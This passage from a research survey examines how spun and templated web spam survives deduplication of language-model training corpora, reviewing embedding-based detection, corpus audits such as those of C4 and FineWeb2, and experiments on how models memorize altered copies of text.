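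Paraphrases by language models are a stricter test of whether a detector can recognize meaning. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model such as GPT-4 reword benchmark questions. The opening of one question, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". For each of three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they mixed 100 rephrased pairs with 100 random pairs and measured the detectors' F1 scores.

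| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embeddings, then a check by a language model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The procedure tested each paraphrase for overlap with the original and replaced it if there was any. Only paraphrases that could evade this kind of test remained, so the zeros are not really a finding. A spammer who runs copies through CopyScape before posting them filters them in the same way.

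The embedding results are more informative, though uneven. The multilingual model's F1 of 0.111 on the rephrased history questions means that it recognized at most 11 of the 100. Oddly, the same model scored 0.985 when the questions were translated into Chinese. The English model scored 0.179 or less on the Chinese translations in all three subjects. An English-only embedding model would presumably also miss spam translated into another language.

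Newer tests use whole passages. PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 with paragraphs that language models had paraphrased. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), simple embedding similarity found the replaced paragraphs fairly easily, and the set-up was unrealistic. The organizers designed the next round to resemble the work of someone trying to produce papers with little effort and avoid getting caught. Four language models wrote the plagiarized text, and entrants had to find the scientific papers it came from (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). Six teams sent in 26 entries and clearly beat the organizers' baselines.

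These results suggest that fluent paraphrasing by itself does not prevent embeddings from matching a text to its source, since the meaning survives. But searching for the source of a suspicious passage is easier than deduplicating a crawl. The searcher already knows which passages to check, and a wrong suggestion does little harm because nobody deletes text based on it.

### Distinct texts that look like duplicates

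The main objection to semantic deduplication is that documents on the same subject also have similar embeddings, so a similarity threshold low enough to catch every spun copy may delete independent articles.

Yang and colleagues found that the right similarity threshold depends on the subject. Different algebra questions resemble each other closely, so a threshold of 0.4 would match many unrelated ones. Raising it to 0.8 solves that problem but misses many rephrased sociology questions. A web crawl covers far more subjects, and pages in technical fields share a lot of vocabulary.

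Li and colleagues measured how often a high similarity is misleading. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to check whether pairs of documents at different levels of cosine similarity were duplicates. The middle column shows the share of pairs that were not.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong, judging by one pair | Wrong, after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
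| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Even above 0.99, more than a third of the matches were wrong. If MinHash had already removed the most obvious copies from this text, the error rate would be lower on an uncleaned crawl. It also depends on what GPT-4o labeled a duplicate, and it is debatable whether two tax calculators that differ only in the tax rate are duplicates.

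The third column shows the effect of a voting system that Li and colleagues designed to reduce these errors. Each match adds points to a document's score, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one above 0.99, and the pipeline treats the document as redundant only if the total exceeds 10. A document therefore needs at least two matches if they are above 0.99, or six if they are between 0.90 and 0.92. This suits spam campaigns, which tend to have many copies, but it never flags an isolated pair, however similar the two pages are.

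Voting still leaves many mistakes. Semantic deduplication removed about 1.55 billion pages from this corpus, and even at the lowest error rate in the table, 21.9%, about 340 million of them would have been distinct documents. Li and colleagues nevertheless report better models with this stage than without it, so removing repetition may have helped more than losing distinct documents hurt. But their comparison averages results over standard benchmarks, so it would not reveal the loss of a few rare documents on an obscure subject.

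Large clusters make the problem worse. Suppose two unrelated documents in a cluster have a probability *q* of scoring above the threshold. If these chances are independent, a document with *n* unrelated neighbours has at least one false match with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With *q* at one in 100,000 and 100,000 neighbours, this is 63%. A test with 100 random pairs, like the one by Yang and colleagues, would almost certainly find no errors at that value of *q*. Good scores on small tests are therefore weak evidence of how much distinct text a method would delete from a crawl.

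Thresholds also don't carry over from one embedding model to another, because each model spreads its vectors differently. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the guide to a widely available tool, gives a default ε of 0.01, which means a threshold of 0.99, but its opening example uses 0.93. The guide advises against general language models such as OPT and recommends models trained to compare sentences. SemDeDup and D4 both used OPT, so newer embedding models might improve on their results.

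The choice of similarity threshold also depends on its purpose. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, removed training claims with a similarity of 0.70 or more to one another for variety, but used a threshold of 0.90 when comparing training claims with test data.

Developers disagree most about templated text. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, used embeddings because MinHash would have deleted prompts that shared a template but described different pictures. Li and colleagues used embeddings for nearly the opposite reason, to delete pages that shared a template and differed only in a few values. Both choices can make sense, because the changed words in a short prompt may carry most of its meaning, while one number on a long page hardly affects the page's embedding. Yang and colleagues found two mathematics problems that differed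 only in their names and numbers, and left open whether they counted as duplicates.

One way to reduce wrong deletions is to use embeddings only to propose pairs and a language model to classify them as duplicates or not. Yang and colleagues did this for their benchmark questions, and it gave the most consistent scores. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) describes a similar design for whole documents, in which a language model is used only for the borderline cases. This limits the amount of computation, which would otherwise be a serious obstacle because a web corpus has billions of pages, while a benchmark has at most some thousands of questions.

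### Long pages and short comments

Many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. The model that Silcock and colleagues used takes the first 512 tokens of an article, or about 400 words, and NVIDIA's configuration example has the same limit. Text beyond the limit does not affect the embedding.

Two long pages with the same opening and different contents can then look identical, a particular risk with templates that begin with a standard introduction. A spammer can also hide an entire spun article from the detector by putting 400 words of fresh text above it. Comments usually come after the main text, so on a long page the detector would ignore them too.

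A model can also give too much weight to the opening even when it processes more of the text. Li and colleagues rejected one embedding model, jina-v3, for what they call a severe "prefix bias". More than 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong.

*ManufactuBERT* avoided the cut-off by dividing each long document into chunks of 512 tokens and averaging the chunks' embeddings. RETSim does the same with chunks of 512 characters. The average reflects the whole page, but a shared passage has less influence on it. Suppose two pages of ten chunks each share exactly one chunk and are otherwise unrelated, with the vectors of different chunks at right angles. The cosine similarity of the averages is then only 0.1. Real pages would score higher because the vectors of unrelated text are rarely that far apart, but the shared passage would still add little.

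RETSim can instead compare the chunks one by one, which is better suited to finding a copied section within a longer page but produces many more vectors to store and compare. The nine-slot spam comment would also fill less than half of a 512-character chunk, so the surrounding text would still affect the match.

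## What audits find in corpora that were already cleaned

Developers usually remove the duplicates they can find before releasing a corpus. Researchers who searched released corpora again, with other methods or stricter settings, still found templated pages, machine translations and content farms, though they were not trying to count spun text.

### Near-duplicate clusters

In a 2021 study, Lee and colleagues searched four English datasets for repeated text. Two were C4 and RealNews, whose developers had already removed some repetition. The others were Wiki-40B, a set of Wikipedia articles, and LM1B, a collection of single sentences from news commentary. Lee and colleagues used MinHash to find near-duplicate documents and a suffix array to find repeated runs of at least 50 tokens.

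| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated run |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The first C4 figure may be slightly low, because the dataset sizes in the paper's appendix imply that MinHash removed 3.9% of documents. LM1B has few repeated runs because most of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

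Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each. Much of the text was the same except for the names of places, businesses or products. One page advertised about six flights a week from Halifax to Basel, and its near-duplicate advertised about seven a week from Maui to Dubrovnik. Other templates offered parking near a named restaurant or listed whether a named film was on Netflix.

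For some websites, every page in C4 was a near-duplicate, including all 1,786 pages from keywordsking.com and all 984 from swarovskijewelryoutlet.org. The names suggest search spam, but Lee and colleagues say only that such sites tend to sell many similar products.

The suffix array also found a 61-word passage of garbled wedding advice that appeared 61,036 times in C4. It starts in the middle of a sentence, so the words before it probably varied from page to page. That would explain how it got past C4's original deduplication, which looked for repeated passages of three sentences.

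To test the effect of removing duplicates, Lee and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt and others from the first 32 tokens of a document. The table shows how many of the tokens generated after one pass through the training data belonged to a run of 50 or more copied from that data.

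| Training data | No prompt | Prompt from a duplicated document | Prompt from a unique document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 35.88% | 0.42% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 3.34% | 0.42% |
| Repeated runs removed | 0.14% | 5.71% | 0.22% |

Either method cut unprompted copying by at least a factor of ten. Removing near-duplicates made no difference for unique documents, which suggests that the duplicates had caused most of the copying.

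Most of the copied text came from advertisements. One passage from a contractor's advertisement appeared 5,497 times in C4, and one about holiday lodges appeared 571 times. But the model also reproduced a passage about power washing that appeared verbatim only once. This passage names both Wyoming and Winfield, Illinois, and reads like a template for local services. The model may have learned it from versions for other towns, although Lee and colleagues did not search for any.

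MinHash and the search for repeated 50-token runs both depend on long stretches of shared wording. In C4, 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated run of 50 tokens, so the two methods largely found the same kind of page. Neither would detect spun text with a word changed in every line.

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes the near-duplicate clusters in a much larger collection of 99 Common Crawl snapshots and several curated sources. Small clusters were typically versions of one page, such as a staff list edited over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contained standard business text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

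The report does not mention spam in these clusters or give the share of each type. The clusters came from the same MinHash run that cleaned the corpus, so they show what the developers found and removed. That run used 13-word shingles. If a spinner replaces one word in fifty at random, the copy's similarity to its source on such shingles is only about 0.62, so even light spinning could keep a campaign out of the clusters.

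### Documents of exactly the same length

An audit can also look for signs of mass production without comparing any wording. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. They first counted exact duplicates by hashing each document. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus built to resemble the training data of Meta's LLaMA, had an identical copy. So did more than 60% of those in The Pile, another open corpus, mainly because its developers deliberately included some sources more than once. In OSCAR, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times.

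C4 had no exact duplicates because its developers had removed them, but Elazar and colleagues found signs of templated pages by counting how many documents there were of each length in characters. These counts normally change smoothly from one length to the next, so a spike suggests that a program wrote the documents of that length. One spike came from a reverse phone lookup site with a page for every number. The phone numbers were all the same length, so the pages were too.

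Other spikes contained many different orderings of the same keywords, which Elazar and colleagues thought were probably written for search engines. Reordering words breaks up shingles but doesn't change a document's length, so counting lengths can find spam that MinHash is likely to miss.

Looking for spikes in document length works only if many copies are exactly the same length. The plumbing advertisements for Leeds and Derby meet this condition because both names have five letters. The spun version is one character longer than the original because "dripping" replaces "leaking", and such differences add up in a longer text. If a spinner makes 100 independent substitutions and each typically changes the length by three characters in either direction, the copies will typically differ from the average length by about √100 × 3 = 30 characters. The lengths of a few hundred copies would then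 be too spread out to produce a visible spike.

Elazar and colleagues do not report how many pages the keyword clusters contained, so their audit shows that search spam survived in C4 but not how much.

### Content farms and machine translation

The audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 found its content farm mainly through web addresses. Šuppa and colleagues asked a language model to find systematic defects in the corpus, without suggesting what these might be. They gave it tools for querying the corpus and let it inspect up to 300 documents per run. In each of three runs, the model singled out pages on subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app, both part of Google's Firebase hosting service.

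These pages came from 2,851 hosts. They were rare before 2022 and peaked at 38.7% of the Slovak pages in one 2023 crawl. They were more than twice as long as the average page, so the farm accounted for 5.32% of the corpus's documents but 12.3% of its words.

A native speaker then labelled a sample of pages without knowing where they came from. A page counted as defective if it was junk or not in Slovak. Fourteen of the 19 pages from the farm were defective, compared with 2 of 25 random pages. If the sample is representative, defective pages from the farm make up about 3.9% of the corpus. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.7% to 4.7%, because so few pages were labelled.

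The model also proposed three overlapping rules for finding pornographic spam, some of it meaningless strings of words. Each rule matched between 0.20% and 0.39% of the corpus, and the native speaker judged most of the sampled pages defective. Another rule was meant to catch a farm of machine-translated pages, but only 1 of its 14 labelled pages was defective, so a metadata pattern that looks like spam can match mostly usable text.

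Of these audits, this one comes closest to measuring spam in a cleaned corpus, but Šuppa and colleagues estimated how many of the selected pages were bad, not how many bad pages their rules missed. The rules depend on information such as host names and counts of obscene words, so a few spun articles on an ordinary blog would not stand out.

Web addresses can also reveal machine translation, another technique on Google's list of scaled content abuse. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4. It classified 42,765 pages, or 29.8%, as machine-translated because their addresses contained a Yiddish language code and seemed to belong to one of many automatically generated versions of a site.

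The share is probably so high because mC4 has only about 140,000 Yiddish pages, so a few large multilingual sites could supply much of the text. The method would miss translations without a language code in the URL, and it could wrongly include some human translations. MinHash would not detect the translations, because a page and its translation share almost no shingles.

### AI-written pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated that 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites.

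AI detectors make many errors on web pages, so the researchers had to correct for them. The basic idea is that a detector flags some AI-written pages correctly and some human-written pages by mistake. If the true share of AI pages is θ, the detector's sensitivity is *s* and its false-positive rate is *e*, the share of pages it flags is:

f = θs + (1 − θ)e

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (f − e) / (s − e)

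The main detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English-only pages. If it flagged 25% of English-only pages, the estimated true share of AI text would be (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. On bilingual pages its false-positive rate was 28.5%, so the same 25% would be consistent with no AI text. Unlike this simplified calculation, the full model combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary with the type of page.

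Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, assuming that language models had written almost none of the text. The false positives tended to come from the same sites, which suggests that site templates were triggering the detector. Older spun pages would also count as human-written, because spinners at the time mostly used synonym dictionaries.

The 24% includes honest pages whose authors used AI to edit their writing, so it is not an estimate of spam. It also describes the crawl before any cleaning.

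A second study, *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), comes somewhat closer to cleaned data. It looked for English websites whose text was mostly machine-written, judging each site on 15 pages that had passed the quality filter from Dolma, an open training corpus. It also excluded pages that shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site. Among sites whose earliest sampled page was from January to July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% for the second half of 2022.

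He and colleagues call this a lower bound because their detector missed every test site they generated with some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of ordinary websites from 2014.

Some of the sites belonged to networks. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one fictitious author. Another 32 sites looked identical and linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to boost search rankings. These networks have the same purpose as older spun spam, but the study did not test whether their articles were versions of one another or compare pages across sites, so its figures do not show how many pages would survive deduplication.

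### Altered copies of test problems

Embeddings can find altered copies that word-matching misses. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for versions of benchmark problems, which researchers use to test models. Developers try to remove these problems from training data because training on them may inflate a model's score.

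The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the finetuning data, the examples that developers use to train a model further after pretraining. It worked as follows:

1. An embedding model turned about 260 GB of text into vectors.
2. For each test problem, software retrieved the training texts with the most similar vectors.
3. A language model judged whether each of the 100 closest matches from each dataset was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model then checked the matches that the first one had accepted.

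In one audit, researchers found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 75.9% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces. They then tried common filters on the duplicate pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, plus shared runs of 13 words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| The filter from the *Olmo 3* report | 5.83% | 0.10% |
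| All the filters they tried | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are so low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed any duplicates that word-matching could easily catch.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. A training text counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. Two programmers who independently write code to flatten a nested list would therefore produce duplicates. The result shows that word-matching can miss texts with equivalent content. The search started from benchmark problems, so it does not measure how much spam remains in the corpus.

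The CodeForces figure is sensitive to errors by the judge. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, an error rate of only 1.4% would be enough to give 75.9% of problems at least one false duplicate:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76

The second check should have removed many of these errors. The closest matches are better evidence that the duplicates are real. For 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, the judge labeled the closest match a duplicate. Even if it wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-duplicates, about 24% of the problems would have a true duplicate as their closest match. The judge also missed some true duplicates, and a larger search would probably have found more.

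Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether such duplicates affect a model by finetuning three models on 10,000 examples, which included four rewritten versions of each of 125 reasoning problems. After ten passes, the models scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models finetuned on clean data, both on the problems that had been rewritten and on 125 others from the same benchmark.

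### The missing estimate of spun text

None of these studies estimates how much of a pretraining corpus is spun. Those that find spam identify it by features such as host names or identical lengths, and none checks whether the pages are rewrites of a common source.

Running the original detector again cannot show how much spun spam remains. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 spun pages and MinHash removes 2,000 of them. A second run with the same settings would find nothing more, just as it would if the first run had removed all 100,000. New random hash functions might catch a few lightly spun pages that were just below the cutoff, but they would hardly help with heavier spinning, because two heavily spun copies almost never become a candidate pair.

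Researchers can instead search for spam they already know about. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for example, searched FineWeb for one site's maze pages. But such searches can only count pages from known sources.

An audit could directly estimate the share of pages in a corpus that have spun copies by starting from a random sample. For each sampled page, software would search the corpus for texts with similar embeddings, and a person or a language model would decide whether any of them came from the same source as the page. As long as the search missed few copies, the share of sampled pages with a spun copy would estimate the share in the whole corpus.

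The search would have to cover the entire corpus. On the wikis that Zhang, Wang and Voelker studied, 80% of spun campaigns had nine pages or fewer. A page from a nine-page campaign has eight other versions, and the chance that a random 1% of the corpus contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7%

An audit that embedded only 1% of a corpus, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's pretraining data, would miss most small spam campaigns. A large developer would have enough compute to embed the whole corpus.

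Deciding which matches are spun may be harder. Even pages with almost identical embeddings are often independent texts, and a genuine copy could be a syndicated article or a later version of the same page. An audit of spun text would therefore need pages of known origin to measure how often its judge is wrong.

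## Whether models memorize altered copies

In 2022, studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues showed that exact repetition strongly increases memorization, and that models reproduce more training text when given longer prompts. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), results like these gave developers a reason to deduplicate training data to protect against leaks. But the 2022 results concern identical copies, and a spammer's copies differ from one another.

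### The mosaic memory experiments

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested altered copies by planting them in training data. *Nature Communications* published their study, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, in January 2026. The main experiment had four steps:

1. A language model generated 200 new sequences of exactly 100 tokens each.
2. The researchers picked half of these at random. They made nine altered copies of each one and inserted the original and the copies at random places in a public-domain book.
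3. They took an existing model, usually GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100 of these books, about 8.8 million tokens, in a single pass.
4. They ran a membership inference test, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a sequence's tokens to judge whether the sequence was in the training data.

The test's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.964. Replacing 10% of the tokens in nine of the copies lowered it to 0.923, and replacing every token in those nine lowered it to 0.612.

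To compare altered copies with exact ones, the researchers found the number of exact copies, ν, that would produce the same AUC. The exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, is then the share of one exact copy's effect that each altered copy has:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because one of the ten copies is always the original. In one run, altering 10% of the tokens gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column shows the chance that MinHash would match a page to its source if the page were altered at the same rate. This calculation treats each token as a word and uses five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes.

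| Tokens replaced | Exact duplicate equivalent | Chance of a MinHash match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.78 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.00015% |
| 50% | 0.19 | Practically zero |

Replacing one token in ten therefore reduces a copy's effect on memorization by about a third, but MinHash nearly always fails to detect the altered copy. Across the four model families tested, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with 10% of tokens replaced and from 0.13 to 0.19 with half replaced. Changing the membership test or learning rate hardly affected ρ.

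A membership test can succeed on text that the model cannot recite. The researchers also gave models the first 50 tokens of each planted sequence and scored how closely the continuation matched the real wording, using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the average score was 0.31 after ten exact copies, 0.17 when nine of the ten had 10% of their tokens replaced, and 0.06 after a single copy. Even with ten exact copies, the model reproduced only 5 of the 100 sequences perfectly. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, copies with half their tokens replaced did not raise the score. Heavily altered copies can therefore leave a detectable trace without making the text easier to extract.

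Other experiments inserted tokens, deleted them or changed their order.

| Alteration | Exact duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|
| One random token between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the training data | 0.48 |
| One random token between all single tokens | 0.21 |
| 10-token pieces shuffled until half of all token pairs are in reverse order | 0.44 |
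| 10-token pieces scattered separately | 0.31 |
| 20 evenly spaced tokens deleted | 0.38 |

Pieces that stay near each other have more effect than the same pieces scattered through the corpus, so the model must be learning some of the connections between them. Order still matters a good deal, since reversing only 10% of token pairs lowered ρ to about 0.53. The deletion result is the most relevant to deduplication. Deletion left no run of more than four tokens intact, so these copies shared no five-token shingle with the original, yet each still had more than a third of an exact copy's effect.

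### Shared wording and shared meaning

To test whether a copy's meaning contributes to memorization, Shilov and colleagues compared random replacement tokens with tokens that had a high probability in context according to another model. With 10% of tokens replaced, ρ was 0.54 for random tokens and 0.65 for plausible ones. Replacing 15% with plausible tokens lowered ρ to 0.52, just below the result for 10% random tokens. Plausible tokens are not always synonyms, since "small" fits most sentences that contain "large", but dictionary spinners also make many poor substitutions.

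They then asked three language models to paraphrase the planted sequences freely.

| Source of the altered copies | Four-token runs shared with the original | Exact duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B paraphrases | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B paraphrases | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o paraphrases | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 25% random replacement | 32.8 | 0.29 |
| 20% random replacement | 41.8 | 0.34 |

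The paraphrases with the most shared wording had the largest effect, and the researchers concluded that memorization depends mainly on shared tokens. But meaning may also contribute. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared slightly fewer four-token runs with the original than the copies with 25% random replacement did, but had a larger effect. The researchers also caution that their models were small and that they further trained existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. There is some evidence that larger models respond more to shared meaning.

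News articles show a similar result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, collected 200 articles that had natural near-copies, mostly from syndication. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the near-copies but not on the articles themselves, then applied a membership test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts as training data. The test flagged 99.7% of the absent articles. Some other tests on the same model flagged fewer of them, but even the lowest rate was 58%, at a nominal error rate of 5%.

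Liu and colleagues deduplicated the data using MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 and retrained the model, but this did not solve the problem. Near-copies with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7 remained, and the test wrongly flagged about 92% of the articles they resembled, again with a nominal error rate of 5%. It flagged 10% when the only related texts in the training data were paraphrases with almost no shared shingles. However, heavier training on a different set of news texts made even such paraphrases detectable.

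An article with a quarter of its words replaced has a similarity of about 0.13 to its source, which is between the similarities of the two kinds of copy that Liu and colleagues tested. They also fine-tuned an existing model, so their error rates may not apply to pretraining. Their experiment does show that a membership test can be positive for a text because the model trained on another version of it. A model that appears to have trained on a particular spam page may therefore have trained only on other versions from the same campaign.

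### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues also searched for natural near-copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus. Its developers had removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 on 13-token shingles. The researchers took 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times in the corpus and looked for other passages within a given edit distance, counted in tokens.

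On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had another 3,000 near-copies within 10 edits and over 20,000 within 50. When the researchers planted near-copies from SlimPajama in training data, ρ, the effect of a near-copy on memorization relative to that of an exact copy, was 0.71 for those within 10 edits and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away. At 0.71 each, the 3,000 closest near-copies would have the effect of about 2,100 exact copies, roughly twice that of the 1,000 actual exact copies.

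Removing repeated 50-token passages would have eliminated many of these near-copies, but about 2,500 per sequence within 20 edits would have remained. The researchers estimated these counts by scanning 5% of the corpus and scaling up. They chose sequences with many exact copies, so a typical passage has far fewer near-copies. Their examples include software licences, book excerpts and templated Wikipedia articles about French communes. The results show that document-level deduplication leaves many altered copies in the corpus, though they don't measure spam.

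Two observational studies link memorization to duplication, including near-duplication. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages that models had copied from their training data. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, the copies of these passages were often in near-duplicate documents, and passages with only one copy were rare. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used duplicate counts to predict which texts a model would memorize. On one collection of chatbot conversations, the counts had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the model's loss. This result combines exact and near-duplicates, so the contribution of the near-duplicates is unknown.

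### The combined effect of 100 spun copies

Suppose a spammer posts 100 versions of an article, each with a random 10% of the words replaced. With ρ at 0.65, their combined effect on a passage of the source article is:

100 × 0.65 = 65 exact copies

With a quarter of the words replaced, it would be 40. These figures are extrapolations from an experiment with nine altered copies and one exact copy. The value of ρ might change in a larger campaign or if the source article is not in the corpus.

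Training on one spun version also increases memorization of the others. If each replaced word has three equally likely alternatives, two versions differ in about 19% of their words. Interpolating between Shilov and colleagues' results gives a ρ of about 0.47 at that distance, so the other 99 versions would increase memorization of a passage in any one version about as much as 47 exact copies would.

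Deduplication would reduce 100 exact copies to one. But two spun versions have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.22, and MinHash with the same settings as before would match them about 0.007% of the time. The 100 spun versions form 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.3, and almost all the copies would stay in the corpus. A lightly spun campaign could therefore cause far more memorization than a much larger campaign of identical pages.

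### Repetition over a full pretraining run

Whether the equivalent of 65 copies is enough to matter depends on the rest of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one or eight billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text with planted passages. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted text made up at most 0.08% of the total.

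The table shows how well a loss-based membership test worked after 500 billion tokens. The book passages came from little-known books, and the biographies were fictional and followed a single template.

| Copies | Books, 1B model | Biographies, 1B model | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
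| 64 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy was almost undetectable, while 64 copies were clearly detectable in the larger model. A campaign equivalent to 65 exact copies would be in the same range. But Wei and colleagues found that the same passages had less effect when the corpus was larger. Olmo 3's training mix had nine times as many web tokens as the larger Hubble corpus. If only the number of copies per token matters, 65 copies in Olmo 3's mix would be equivalent to about seven in that Hubble corpus, which is near the low end of the table. A bigger model would partly offset this, because bigger models memorize after fewer repetitions.

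Dilution may also explain why one test did not find higher detection scores for sentences with more copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B on sentences from the middle of books. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999, with heavily overlapping error ranges. The model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so 100 to 999 copies are equivalent to about 12 to 125 in Hubble's 500 billion. Hubble's smaller model scored 0.55 on book passages with 16 copies and 0.73 with 64, so 0.57 is not surprising. The test also used edited sentences from the same sources as its negatives. If memorization carries over to altered copies, these negatives would also have scored more like training text, which would lower the AUC.

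The timing of repetition also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues tested this in separate Hubble runs on 100 billion tokens by inserting all the passages during one part of training. The final one-billion-parameter model had not retained the passages when they appeared only in the first quarter. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than when copies were spread throughout training. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so spun copies would probably appear throughout training and keep reinforcing what the model had memorized.

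Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased each copy differently, and a program checked that each biography still contained all the facts. After training on paraphrases, the eight-billion-parameter model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time when given the rest of the biography, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When given only the person's name, it did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Seeing the facts in varied wording may have made them easier to retrieve from an unfamiliar prompt.

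On the MMLU questions, by contrast, models trained on paraphrases did no better than chance on the originals. A change of wording can therefore prevent a model from using what it saw in training. The biographies may have been easier because their names and facts stayed the same in every version. Spinning also leaves some words unchanged, because they are not in the spinner's dictionary. A company name or phone number that recurs in hundreds of spun advertisements may be easier for a model to learn than the sentences around it, though nobody has tested this on spam.

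### What a template leaves in a model

A template with 50 services and 1,000 towns can produce 50,000 pages. The fixed wording appears on every page, each service on 1,000 pages and each town on 50, but each pairing, such as "plumber" with "Leeds", appears on only one. A model trained on all 50,000 pages would probably learn the fixed wording thoroughly and retain little about individual pages.

Hubble's biographies provide some evidence for both predictions. Their sentences follow templates with slots for names, places and dates, as in "Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona". Models trained on some of the biographies gave higher probabilities to unseen ones than models trained on none. They had learned something general about the template, although this could include which nationalities and universities are common as well as the fixed wording.

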